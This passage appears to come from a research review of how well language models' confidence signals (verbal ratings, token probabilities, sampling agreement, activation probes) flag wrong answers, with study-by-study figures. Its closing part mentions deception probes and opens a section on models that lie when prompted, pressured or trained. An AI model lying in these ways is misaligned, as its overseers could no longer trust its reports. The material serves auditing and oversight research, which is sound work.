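The first hypothesis was that verbal confidence would rank answers similarly however the researchers asked for it. They used three formats: a whole number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and none for a pass. They required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between each pair of formats, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.126 between number and label, 0.247 between label and choice, and −0.069 between number and choice.

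Under the third format's scoring rule, a model with probability p of being right can expect p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 points from answering, so it should pass only when p is below two thirds. The models stated a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, yet they passed on 26.8% of those questions. The low correlation coefficients are partly due to the models using few different confidence values, mostly near the top of the scale.

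Ghosh and colleagues compared the three signals on the 842 test questions for which they had all three. The models had answered 28% of these questions correctly.

| Signal | ECE (10 bins) | Reliability (a penalty) | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | 0.033 | 0.0017 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Activation probe | 0.034 | 0.0022 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.068 | 0.0081 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

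Verbal confidence had the lowest ECE, but sampling agreement had about twice the resolution and the best Brier score. Always predicting the average accuracy would give a Brier score of 0.202, which is also the maximum possible resolution here. Verbal confidence reached 16% of that maximum, the probe 25% and sampling agreement 31%. Sampling agreement required ten answers per question, so it used about ten times as much compute.

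The low ECE of verbal confidence is less impressive than it looks, because Ghosh and colleagues had recalibrated the models' labels separately for each combination of model and task. In nine of the ten combinations, the corrected value never exceeded 0.5. The corrected values stayed close to the average accuracy, much like a constant prediction. Pooling the combinations may also inflate the signal's resolution. Suppose half the questions came from a task with 10% accuracy and half from one with 46%. A forecaster who knew only those two averages would have a resolution of 0.032, the same as verbal confidence.

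None of the five hypotheses passed in full.

| Hypothesis | Outcome |
|---|---|
| H0: verbal confidence ranks answers similarly in all three formats | Falsified |
| H1: sampling agreement has the best calibration, then the probe, then verbal confidence | Falsified: on all test questions the ECEs were 0.043, 0.037 and 0.036, a difference that could be chance |
| H2: disagreements between verbal confidence and the other signals follow features of the question, and do so across models and tasks | Not supported |
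| H3: the base and instruct versions differ in how verbal confidence relates to the other signals | Untested, because the base model used essentially two of the five labels |
| H4: probes become informative at an earlier layer for recall than for reasoning, and earlier in larger models | Partly supported: a difference between tasks, none by size |

The failure of H2 shows how a threshold can create a pattern. With a cut-off of 0.5, the researchers counted 90 answers with low verbal confidence and high sampling agreement, and only 9 with high verbal confidence and low sampling agreement. The corrected verbal confidence hardly ever exceeded 0.5, so few answers could fall into the second group. The average difference between the two signals was close to zero, so the imbalance in counts does not show that verbal confidence was too low overall.

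The study covers one model family, and its matched questions come from only 10 of the 30 combinations. It used far more responses for its result on verbal formats than for its ranking of the three signals.

### Difficult questions and wrong answers

A confidence signal can separate right answers from wrong ones even if it only tracks how difficult the questions are. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 easy questions correctly and 30 of 100 hard ones, and its confidence is 0.9 on every easy question and 0.5 on every hard one. The AUROC across all 200 questions is 0.81, even though right and wrong answers within each group have the same score.

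Ghosh and colleagues' probes may work partly in this way. The researchers trained them to predict whether ten sampled answers would disagree more than the median for that model and task, not whether an answer would be correct, using activations recorded before the model began to answer. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.65 at an average of 7% of the way through the network on recall questions, compared with 28% on mathematics. But in 9 of the 11 recall combinations, a classifier that used only weighted word counts from the question did at least as well as the probe at that layer. The early signal may therefore reflect the wording of the question rather than an attempt to recall an answer.

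Deeper layers improved the probe, which at its best layer beat the word counts in all 11 combinations, by 0.04 to 0.13 in AUROC. Picking the best of 21 layers after measuring them all exaggerates that lead somewhat.

The difference between tasks is also less certain than it looks from the averages. In the pre-registered test with five layers, the signal appeared earlier for recall questions, by 14 percentage points of network depth, but a stricter significance test gave a borderline result (p = 0.052). After seeing these first results, the researchers designed an analysis of 21 layers and found a gap of 21 points. Without GSM8K, the gap falls to 13 points.

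*Same Answer, Different Confidence* tested whether verbal confidence responds to the answer by holding the question fixed and changing the answer. It used five instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question sets. The researchers wrote either the reference answer or another model's wrong answer into the reply and let the model add only the probability. Over 12,540 pairs, the right answer received on average only 0.056 more confidence than the wrong one. It scored higher in 32% of pairs, the same in 46% and lower in 22%. Counting each tie as half a win, the right answer won 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

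The spelling of a right answer made more difference. On the trivia questions, the standard form of the reference answer received 0.114 more confidence than the first accepted alternative. When the researchers used that alternative as the right answer, wrong answers scored slightly higher than right ones. On questions a model had got wrong, its own wrong answer received about as much confidence as the reference answer and 0.044 more than another model's wrong answer. Confidence did depend somewhat on the answer, since an answer to an unrelated question received only 0.183 on average.

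This was a harder test than most audits, because every pair came from a question that at least one other model had answered wrongly. The result still helps explain how an ordinary AUROC can reach 0.70, as it did for verbal confidence in the same study, while the model barely distinguishes a right answer from a plausible wrong one. *CALIBER* (2026) uses this distinction in training, where the model learns to give one confidence value before reasoning, for whether it can solve the question, and another afterwards, for whether its answer is right. An auditor can use either kind of signal to choose which questions to check, but needs the second kind to decide between two conflicting answers.

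### The prompt as part of the measurement

Token confidence depends on the text that comes before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed, and changed only the prompt used to compute the token score. With just the question as the prompt, token confidence had an average AUROC of 0.568, compared with 0.702 for verbal confidence. With the prompt that had produced the answer, token confidence reached 0.757, higher than verbal confidence. The average token score also rose from 0.149 to 0.732, so a threshold set under one prompt would not work under the other.

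Most of the gain in AUROC came when the prompt asked for only a short guess. A likely reason is that the model would often answer a bare question with a full sentence, so the probability of a one-name reply depends on style as well as knowledge. In a multiple-choice format, where every prompt asked for a letter, changing the prompt shifted the comparison by only 0.043 on average and never affected which signal ranked answers better.

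Verbal confidence has a similar weakness, because it can change with the wording of the prompt. When Meyer and colleagues asked two models to rate the same fixed answers again using equivalent but differently worded questions, the confidence ratings for 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* that criticism, approval and irrelevant text, when placed before the question, each raised stated confidence and weakened its relation to token confidence.

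Zhang and colleagues' main experiment compared stated and token confidence in 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks. Across individual answers, the average correlation was 0.135, which is too weak for an auditor to use one signal in place of the other. Because token confidence is itself an imperfect guide to correctness, the correlation does not show which signal was wrong. When they averaged both signals over each combination of model, task and prompt, the correlation was 0.483. Such averages can make the signals look much more alike than they are on the individual answers an auditor has to judge.

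The correlation was weakest where models gave nearly the same number every time. Where stated confidence varied more, the rankings agreed better, but the two values also differed more. The researchers also compared stated confidence with semantic entropy on two more tasks with free-form answers, and the relation again varied by task and model.

### Overconfidence and task difficulty

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested 15 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks, using five versions of each prompt. It analysed confidence most closely in five instruction-tuned models. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options, these five models answered 16% to 29% of the questions correctly, and each model's stated confidence exceeded its accuracy by an average of 60 to 78 percentage points. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.61 to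 0.78 for verbal confidence and 0.09 to 0.50 for token confidence. On the four easier benchmarks, verbal confidence usually had a similar or lower ECE than token confidence.

A model that states the same confidence for every answer could produce both results. If it always states 90%, its ECE is zero on a task where it is right 90% of the time and 0.65 on a task where it is right 25% of the time, but its AUROC is 0.5 on both. Large overconfidence on a hard benchmark is therefore weak evidence of whether a signal can rank right answers above wrong ones, and Karmakar and Chatterjee measured calibration, not ranking.

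Instruction tuning seems to strengthen this habit. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, stated confidence had an average expected calibration error of 0.287 in instruction-tuned models and 0.191 in base models. Stated confidence correlated slightly better with token confidence in the tuned models (0.172 versus 0.118), though that difference could be due to chance.

Newer and larger models still overstate their accuracy. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) reports results for eight recent models. On MMLU-Pro, their more confident answers were usually more accurate, but several models were strongly overconfident. On MMMU-Pro, which combines text and images, all eight were overconfident on average. Claude Sonnet 5 overstated its accuracy by 10.1 percentage points, and the most overconfident model did so by 59.6 points.

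### Useful discrimination and longer reasoning

Some of the better results come from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models on 17 tasks. It measured verbal confidence, agreement among repeated answers, and the average of the two. The table gives mean AUROCs.

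| Subject | Verbal confidence, one answer | Agreement, two answers | Both combined, two answers | Both combined, eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.706 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Other sciences | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.633 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

With two answers, agreement can only be 0.5 or 1, which gives many right and wrong answers the same score. Verbal confidence can break these ties, which may explain why combining the two signals helped so much with just one extra answer. Results also varied by subject. Verbal confidence from one answer had an AUROC of 0.79 in engineering and business but only 0.57 in law. Combining the signals worked best in mathematics. Del and colleagues suggest this is because developers train reasoning models heavily on mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

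Meyer and colleagues obtained still higher values from two recent models on 99 trivia questions. Confidence stated along with the answer had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5. These figures are imprecise because DeepSeek Flash made only nine errors and Claude Sonnet 5 only eight, but both are far above chance. Stated confidence can also improve accuracy. Zhang and colleagues drew 16 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 nano and treated each answer as a vote. Accuracy was 73.1% when every vote counted equally and 78.3% when each vote was weighted by its stated confidence.

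*Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) measured DeepSeek R1-32B's stated confidence after different amounts of reasoning on 270 questions about facts and mathematics. Whenever the model was about to stop reasoning too early, a program added "Wait" to make it continue. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.56 without reasoning, 0.80 with a few hundred tokens of reasoning, and 0.88 with the longest reasoning. Average confidence in right answers stayed near 95%, while confidence in wrong ones fell to about 80%.

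Reasoning also made the answers more accurate, so the AUROCs before and after reasoning describe different mixes of errors. This matters less for the fact questions, where about 200 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy only from 51% to 53% but raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84. Semantic entropy, computed from ten answers without reasoning, reached an AUROC of 0.89 with a similar number of tokens. Its lead was larger on mathematics (0.86 compared with 0.73), but the most frequent sampled answer was right only 25% of the time, compared with 56% for the answers after reasoning.

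Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden sense of its own uncertainty and has to discover it by exploring alternatives. Their evidence is that a second model could estimate very similar confidence values from the reasoning text alone. This shows that the text contains the information, but the first model could have had some of it before it reasoned. An AUROC of 0.66 on fact questions without any reasoning suggests that it did. In steering experiments, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues also found that Gemma 3 27B had stored an evaluation before it wrote its rating.

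*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) argues that reasoning beyond a certain length makes models overconfident, but its evidence is weak. It comes from 47 trick questions and one model with 8 billion parameters. Expected calibration error (ECE) improved with more reasoning, falling from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.050 with medium and 0.015 with heavy. The paper also reports that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every length. ECE can't be smaller than that gap, so the two sets of figures can't describe the same answers. The question remains open for harder tasks, but the better evidence supports asking for confidence after reasoning.

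### Scoring programs and errors in reference answers

Every measure in these studies depends on judging which answers are right, usually with a program. Karmakar and Chatterjee's first scoring program read only the first character of each reply. When a prompt asked for reasoning first, replies began with words such as "The" or "Looking", and average measured accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 80% to 14%. When a program searched the same replies for the final answer, measured accuracy was 76%. Comparing confidence with the first program's scores would have shown extreme overconfidence, although most of the answers were right.

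The definition of token confidence can have an equally large effect. A program can use the probability of the chosen letter directly or divide it by the total probability of all permitted letters. For one model and prompt, the first method gave an ECE of 0.891 and the second 0.066. A model may also fail to state a confidence that the program can read. On a sentiment task, Mistral-7B stated a readable confidence in only 0.2% of its replies to one version of the prompt, but did so far more often with other versions. Researchers who drop unreadable replies may be left with an unrepresentative sample.

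Stricter matching rules can favour one signal over another. When *Same Answer, Different Confidence* required an exact match with a reference answer, average accuracy on three question sets fell from 49% to 39%. With a bare question as the prompt, token scores had mostly been below accuracy and verbal confidence above it. The drop therefore moved accuracy closer to the token scores and further from verbal confidence, although neither signal had changed. This shifted the ECE comparison by 0.181 in favour of token confidence.

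Reference answers can be wrong too. Meyer and colleagues read every answer that their program had marked wrong. For DeepSeek Flash, 4 of the 14 were right, and another concerned a disputed question, which they removed. In one case, the reference credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, but the model had correctly answered eight. The corrections raised measured accuracy from 86% to 91% for DeepSeek Flash and from 88% to 92% for Claude Sonnet 5.

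A few such grading mistakes can make a good signal look weaker than it is. Suppose a signal has an AUROC of 0.956 on nine real errors, and the grading program also marks four right answers as wrong. If those four have scores typical of right answers, the measured AUROC falls to (9 × 0.956 + 4 × 0.5) / 13, or about 0.82. This problem is larger for stronger models, because mislabelled answers make up more of their apparent errors. Meyer and colleagues did not check answers marked right, so their data may still count some wrong answers as right because they matched a faulty reference.

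### What an auditor can claim about factual errors

For short factual questions, exam questions and mathematics, an auditor can usually find errors more efficiently by using confidence than by checking answers at random. The auditor still has to test the signal on the specific model, task and prompt, because AUROCs in these studies range from just above 0.5 to above 0.9. These AUROCs come from questions that have answers. On questions about invented things, Mason and Anand found that verbal confidence was higher for fabrications.

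No signal was best in every study. Sampling agreement had the highest resolution in the small models tested by Ghosh and colleagues, who drew ten answers per question. It also helped to detect confident errors in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of an on-device model, whereas signals from a single answer did not. Verbal confidence did better than sampling agreement in the recent models tested by Meyer and colleagues, who drew only three extra answers. Model family and size may also affect the results, and these studies did not vary one factor at a time.

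Many errors may remain even when few answers are flagged. In Meyer and colleagues' tests, all three extra answers agreed with the original wrong answer in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. An auditor who checked only answers with low agreement would have missed these six errors.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* proposes a way to estimate accuracy that doesn't require the model to be well calibrated. The auditor sorts the answers into groups by confidence, checks a random sample from each group, and weights the results by group size. Suppose 70% of answers fall in a high-confidence group and 30% in a low-confidence one. If 90 of 100 checked answers are right in the first group and 40 of 100 in the second, estimated accuracy is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 75%. The standard error is 2.6 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for 200 answers drawn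 at random from the whole set. The estimate would be just as valid if the model had stated 99% confidence in the first group and 95% in the second.

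## Whether a signal found in one model holds in other families and sizes

Most error-detection studies test a signal in a handful of models and report a score for each. An auditor often needs to know whether the signal will work in a model nobody has tested, such as a new release from another developer. Two studies from 2026 measured activation probes in many models, and their results seem to conflict. In one, the signal nearly disappears in some models, including two from Meta's Llama family. In the other, probes work well in all 11 models, and one of those two Llama models has the highest score. The studies trained their probes to predict different things, and only one subtracted the part of the signal that output confidence already provides.

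### A probe for errors that confidence misses

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, asks whether a model's activations contain information about errors that its token probabilities don't reveal. Transformers are the type of network used in nearly all current language models. Carmichael, an independent researcher, has published the code and results.

The test uses Wikipedia articles instead of questions. At each position in an article, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is that token's surprisal. Suppose the model's top candidate has a probability of 0.9 at two positions. At the first, that candidate is correct, and the loss is 0.11. At the second, the actual next token is one the model gave a probability of 0.01, and the loss is 4.61. Confidence is the same at both positions, so it can't show which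 prediction failed, and the test measures whether a probe can.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Record the loss at each position, the highest probability the model gave to any token, and the norm (length) of the activation vector at a chosen layer.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the loss from the other two numbers.
3. Label each position 1 if the actual loss exceeded this prediction and 0 otherwise.
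4. Train a linear probe to predict the label from the activation vector.
5. On other text, measure the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss, after removing from both whatever confidence and the norm explain.

The last step gives a partial correlation. With a single control variable z, the partial correlation between x and y is

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

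For example, if a probe's score correlates at 0.5 with loss and −0.6 with confidence, and loss correlates at −0.7 with confidence, then the partial correlation between the score and loss, controlling for confidence, is only 0.14. Most of the probe's apparent success would then come from its correlation with the model's confidence.

Carmichael uses "observability" to mean only the partial correlation with both controls, and does not claim to measure truth or sound reasoning. A high loss can come from a rare name or unusual phrasing as well as from a gap in the model's knowledge.

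### How much of a probe's score is confidence

In the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, the raw correlation between probe score and loss was 0.514, and the two controls reduced it to 0.289. Across 14 models from six families, Carmichael found that the controls removed an average of 60.3% of the raw correlation (range 43.8% to 75.8%). An earlier version of the paper reported an average of 57.7% over 13 models. A probe with a good raw score may therefore give an auditor little information beyond token confidence, which takes almost no extra computation to obtain.

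How much of the signal survives depends on the choice of controls. Adding entropy as a third control lowered the GPT-2 correlation from 0.289 to 0.211. A stricter test also controls for a small neural network that predicts the loss from the final layer's activations, which determine the token probabilities. This left a correlation of 0.140 at GPT-2's best layer. So about half of the signal that survived the first two controls was also available at the final layer.

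The labels are built from the same two variables that the evaluation later removes, so the method itself could create a correlation. Carmichael checked this by training probes on shuffled labels, which gave an average correlation of only 0.014 in GPT-2. Twenty probes with different random starting weights gave 0.282, with a standard deviation of 0.001. Those probes were all trained on one copy of GPT-2, so the standard deviation doesn't show how much the value would vary if GPT-2 itself were retrained.

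### Observability collapse in the Pythia models

Pythia is a family of open models trained with the same text, tokenizer and general recipe at every size, although the learning rate and batch size changed with size. Comparing its members is therefore closer to a controlled experiment than comparing models from different developers. The table shows Carmichael's results. Layers are successive processing stages, and attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens.

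| Pythia model | Layers | Heads per layer | Observability | With the final-layer control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 0.301 | 0.147 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| 1.4B, text without duplicates | 24 | 16 | 0.100 | −0.012 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 0.240 | 0.110 |
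| 12B | 36 | 40 | 0.238 | 0.097 |

The signal is about 0.10 in the three models with 24 layers and 16 heads, and between 0.21 and 0.38 in the others. Carmichael calls this drop observability collapse. Size alone does not explain it, because the 1B model keeps its signal even though it falls between two collapsed models in size. Probing a different layer did not restore the signal, and a nonlinear probe raised the collapsed values only slightly. "Collapse" overstates the result a little, because a weak signal remains in Pythia 1.4B. The real probe scored 0.106 there, higher than all ten probes trained on shuffled labels.

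The cause is uncertain. No other Pythia model has 24 layers or 16 heads, so the data cannot separate the effect of depth from that of the number of heads. Most configurations also have only one trained network, so an accident of a single training run could look like an effect of architecture. Carmichael reports that the actual pair produces the largest gap of the 28 possible pairs of the eight sizes, which gives a p-value of 1/28, or 0.036. But that calculation assumes the pair was chosen in advance. A researcher who noticed the two lowest values first and then looked for a shared feature would get the same p-value.

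Copies saved during training show that the collapsed model, Pythia 1.4B, once had the signal. After 256 training steps, its observability was 0.297, compared with 0.315 for Pythia 1B. Both fell below 0.15 at around step 16,000. The 1B model recovered by step 32,000 and finished at 0.246, while the 1.4B model recovered briefly at step 64,000 and then fell again to 0.106. Both models steadily improved at predicting text during this time, and the 1.4B model finished with the lower (better) perplexity, 18.4 compared with 20.6.

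An auditor therefore can't assume a probe will work in a model just because the model is generally capable or the probe was validated on an earlier checkpoint. The brief recovery also raises the possibility that the final value depends partly on when training stopped.

### Comparisons between developers

Outside Pythia, the signal holds at every tested size in some families. In Carmichael's measurements, it stays between 0.21 and 0.28 in Qwen 2.5 from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and between 0.29 and 0.30 across four sizes of GPT-2. In Llama, it falls from 0.286 at 1B to 0.091 at 3B and 0.093 at 8B. At 3B, Qwen's value of 0.263 is 2.9 times Llama's, and the ranges don't overlap: all the Qwen probes scored between 0.225 and 0.288, and all the Llama probes between 0.084 and 0.102.

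This is good evidence that these two trained models differ on this measurement. It doesn't establish why, because the developers also used different training data, tokenizers and methods. Even within Llama, the 1B and 3B models differ both in shape and in how Meta distilled them from larger models. The paper treats all comparisons between families as observational and bases its causal claim on Pythia.

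Three of the models in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers* have the same basic shape, with 32 layers, 32 heads and activation vectors of 4,096 numbers. Observability is 0.313 in Mistral 7B, 0.240 in Pythia 6.9B and 0.093 in Llama 3.1 8B. Despite the paper's title, architecture in this sense doesn't determine observability across models trained in different ways.

The evidence for a general effect of family is also weaker than some published summaries suggest. The documentation for Carmichael's code states that family membership explains 91% of the variance, with a p-value of 0.003. The revised paper gives a p-value of 0.053 and an interval of 29% to 98% for the share of variance explained. Four families contribute only one model each. When Carmichael removed one family at a time, the p-value rose as high as 0.125. The appendix describes that result as significant, although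 it is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The division into healthy and collapsed models is also less clear outside Pythia. The paper puts the detection floor at 0.15 and the healthy range at 0.21 or more, and Gemma 3 4B falls between them at 0.191. On separate test text, a nonlinear probe reached 0.172 in the collapsed Pythia 1.4B. A linear probe reached almost the same value, 0.174, in Gemma 3 1B, which the paper groups with the healthy models.

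A low value can also come from training the probe on too little data. Carmichael normally trains on 350 text positions per dimension of the activation vector. Qwen 2.5 0.5B stayed near the detection floor with fewer than 450 positions per dimension and reached its healthy value only above 600. Repeated probes agreed closely even when they had too little data, so close agreement did not show that the data was sufficient. The collapsed models reportedly stayed low with more data, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain their low values.

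The choice of training text also affects a probe's score. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a probe trained on Wikipedia scored 0.255, but one trained on general web text scored −0.029. Carmichael takes this to mean that probes need clean training text. An auditor who used only web text would also have missed the signal in this model. Similarly, a low score for Llama on Wikipedia doesn't rule out a signal, because a probe trained on other text might score higher.

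### The practical value of the remaining signal

An auditor can't tell from a partial correlation of 0.25 or 0.30 how many additional errors a probe would catch. To measure this, Carmichael used confidence and the probe to flag equal shares of tokens, then counted the errors that only the probe flagged. For this test, an error was any token with a loss above the median.

When each method flagged 20% of tokens, the GPT-2 probe caught errors that the other method missed, amounting to 14.9% of all errors. Flagging random tokens instead would have caught 13.0%, since any second set of flags includes some errors that the first missed. The probe's advantage over random flagging was thus 1.9 percentage points, or 2.7 points when each method flagged 10%. Differences between models were also modest. At the 20% setting, the share caught only by the probe was 14.5% in Mistral 7B and 11.6% in the collapsed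 Llama 3.2 3B.

Carmichael then applied the probes trained on Wikipedia, without further training, to three question sets: SQuAD (reading comprehension), MedQA (medical exams) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). In seven of the nine combinations of model and question set, the probes alone caught 10.9% to 13.4% of errors when each method flagged 20% of cases. Carmichael did not calculate how many errors random flagging would have caught in these tests, so these figures don't show that the probes were useful. On fluent falsehoods from TruthfulQA, the probes' AUROC was 0.499, 0.568 and 0.556 in the three models, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

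### High probe scores in the same models

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) obtained much better results on TruthfulQA with a different probe. They gave each model a question with a right or wrong answer from the dataset and stored the activations at the last token. They trained a probe on these activations to predict whether the answer was right, and tested it on questions it had not seen. The AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.97 across 11 models from five families, with 124 million to 14 billion parameters.

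Eight of their models also appear in Carmichael's study, although the two studies may have used different releases of some of them.

| Model | Observability | AUROC for right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | 0.288 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 355M | 0.29 to 0.30 | 0.84 |
| GPT-2 774M | 0.29 to 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.286 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 | 0.97 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 0.92 |
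| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.093 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.214 | 0.95 |

The two columns rank the models very differently by how easy they are to probe. Llama 3.2 3B has the lowest observability but the highest AUROC, while the GPT-2 models have high observability and the lowest AUROCs.

These results are compatible because the two probes measure different things. For a false answer such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the probe from Cho and colleagues reads the activations after the whole answer and estimates whether it is correct. Carmichael's probe reads the activations before a token appears and estimates whether the model will predict that token worse than its confidence suggests. A model could clearly represent that the complete sentence is false and still contain no simple signal of which next-token predictions will fail. Carmichael's probe also performed near chance on fluent falsehoods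 in models whose observability was not reported as collapsed, which further suggests that the two signals are distinct.

The controls differ too. The AUROCs in the table reflect any information that the probe shares with the model's output confidence. On TruthfulQA, this shared information can't account for most of the probe's result, because P(True) and semantic entropy did much worse. But on ordinary question sets, Cho and colleagues found that the output-based signals did about as well as the probe. The probe may add little there, though two detectors with equal AUROCs can still catch different errors. An auditor would have to combine the probe with the output-based signals, or use controls like Carmichael's, to find out whether it adds anything.

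Part of what recurs across the 11 models is a simple geometric pattern. Cho and colleagues projected the activations onto a few directions chosen with the help of the labels, and computed the average position of right answers, μ_c, and of wrong answers, μ_i. They scored a new answer x by its distance from each:

conf(x) = exp(−‖x − μ_c‖) / (exp(−‖x − μ_c‖) + exp(−‖x − μ_i‖))

The score exceeds 0.5 when x lies closer to the average right answer. In nine models, this rule came within 0.02 AUROC of a trained linear probe. Two to eight dimensions were enough in every model, and using more lowered the AUROC. In GPT-2, it fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32.

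The method carried over between families, but each model needed its own labelled answers, directions and averages. The best layer was the last one in the GPT-2 models and between 46% and 75% of the way through the others. Refitting can work with few labelled answers. In GPT-2, 25 gave an AUROC of 0.69, about 90% of the value with all the data.

Changing the questions hurt the probes' performance more than changing the model did. Probes that Cho and colleagues trained on one dataset had AUROCs of only 0.39 to 0.66 on others. Training on several datasets together raised the range to 0.73 to 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. An auditor who refits a probe for a new model using only trivia questions still has little reason to trust it on medical questions.

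### A proposed sensor for false beliefs

Token probabilities require no refitting, since every language model computes them in the same way. *Confidence Cartography* (Sanchez, 2026) proposes using them to detect false beliefs in a model's training text. The paper and its software are on Zenodo, an open archive that does not require peer review.

The method runs a fixed text through the model and records the probability the model gives each actual next token. It does this for a true and a false version of the same claim, then compares the two. For example, "Luke, I am your father" is a popular misquotation of a line from *Star Wars* and a case of the Mandela effect, a false memory that many people share. A model that has read the misquotation often may give it a higher probability than the correct line.

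Sanchez compared these probability ratios with the share of people who hold each false belief, using Pythia models of seven sizes. The rank correlation over 13 items was 0.718 in the 1B model and 0.652 in both the 410M and 6.9B models. Token confidence may therefore track how common a belief is in the training text, whether or not the belief is true. This fits with pretraining, which rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its text.

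Thirteen items give a very imprecise correlation. An approximate 95% interval follows from Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = 0.779 for r = 0.652

standard error = 1 / √(13 − 3) = 0.316

The interval on this scale runs from 0.779 − 1.96 × 0.316 = 0.159 to 0.779 + 1.96 × 0.316 = 1.399, which converts back to a correlation between 0.16 and 0.89. The data are therefore compatible with both a nearly useless sensor and an excellent one. A common adjustment for rank correlations reduces the lower limit to 0.14.

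It is unclear how many items the test used. The *Confidence Cartography* software page describes nine items with human data from YouGov, whose poll asked Americans about nine examples of the effect. But the reported p-value of 0.016 matches a correlation of 0.652 on 13 items. With nine items, the p-value would be about 0.06 and the confidence interval would run from −0.02 to 0.92. Anyone repeating the test would need to know which items it included and, if there were 13, where the human data for the other four came from.

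Results at seven sizes make it less likely that the correlation is an accident of one network. They do not narrow the interval much, because all seven sizes were tested on the same 13 items. If those items happen to suit the method, they can suit it at every size. The models also share a tokenizer and nearly the same training text, so the results do not show whether the correlation holds for another developer's models trained on different data. The results also do not cover the effects of post-training, which can change token probabilities considerably. The software page lists GPT-2, Qwen, Llama and Mistral models as tested, but reports the correlation only for Pythia.

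Carmichael's signal collapses in Pythia 410M but not in Pythia 6.9B, yet Sanchez's Mandela correlation is 0.652 in both. With 13 items, this match cannot prove that Sanchez's signal is equally strong in the two models. But a model can lose Carmichael's signal and keep Sanchez's, because Carmichael's measure removes output confidence and Sanchez's consists of it.

Interpreting a high score is a harder problem for an auditor. On the Mandela items, the version with the higher probability can be a popular falsehood. Sanchez also reports that the 6.9B model's scores separate medical misconceptions from correct statements with 88% accuracy, and in those pairs the true version presumably tends to have the higher probability. On the 25 pairs that the software uses, 88% would be 22 correct, with a 95% interval of roughly 70% to 96%. To interpret the score for a new claim, the auditor would first need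 to know whether the training text mostly repeats the truth or the myth, which is close to what the sensor is meant to detect.

### Effects of size and the gap at the frontier

Larger models do not consistently have stronger signals. Carmichael reports no clear trend in observability across a 64-fold range of Qwen 2.5 sizes. In Cho and colleagues' tests, Llama's AUROC was 0.93 at 1B, 0.97 at 3B and 0.92 at 8B. Semantic entropy also stayed within a narrow range across the models Farquhar and colleagues tested, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters.

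Other results depend on size. Sanchez reports that accuracy on a test of true and false statements rose steadily from 71% in the 160M Pythia model to 92% in the 12B one, even though the Mandela correlation was higher at 1B than at 6.9B. *Caught in the Act* (2025) found that probes for deception performed at chance in 1.5B models. A signal can therefore fail in a small model because the model lacks the relevant representation, which a larger model may have. Work on lie detectors has since extended such comparisons to 31 models.

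None of these probes was tested on a model as large as today's leading systems. Carmichael's largest model has 32 billion parameters, and the largest tested by Cho and colleagues has 14 billion. Outsiders can't run these tests on models whose weights are private, but a developer could run them internally or let an auditor do so.

For private models, outsiders depend mainly on verbal confidence and sampling agreement, and the calibration of verbal confidence varies widely even among recent releases. On one benchmark in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Claude Sonnet 5 overstated its accuracy by about 10 percentage points and another model by about 60. If both stated an average confidence of 80%, the first would be right about 70% of the time and the second about 20%. A confidence threshold chosen for one would be unsafe for the other, even if verbal confidence ranked both models'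 answers equally well.

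## Tests on models that lie or hold trained false beliefs

A lying model internally represents its answer as false, whereas a model that makes an honest mistake may not. If confidence signals reflect this difference, lies might be easier to detect than mistakes. Researchers have tested this on models that deceive on instruction, under pressure or because of training. The signals detected many prompted lies but did much worse on lies that resulted from training, and in some of the training cases it is unclear whether the model was lying.

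### Belief and commitment

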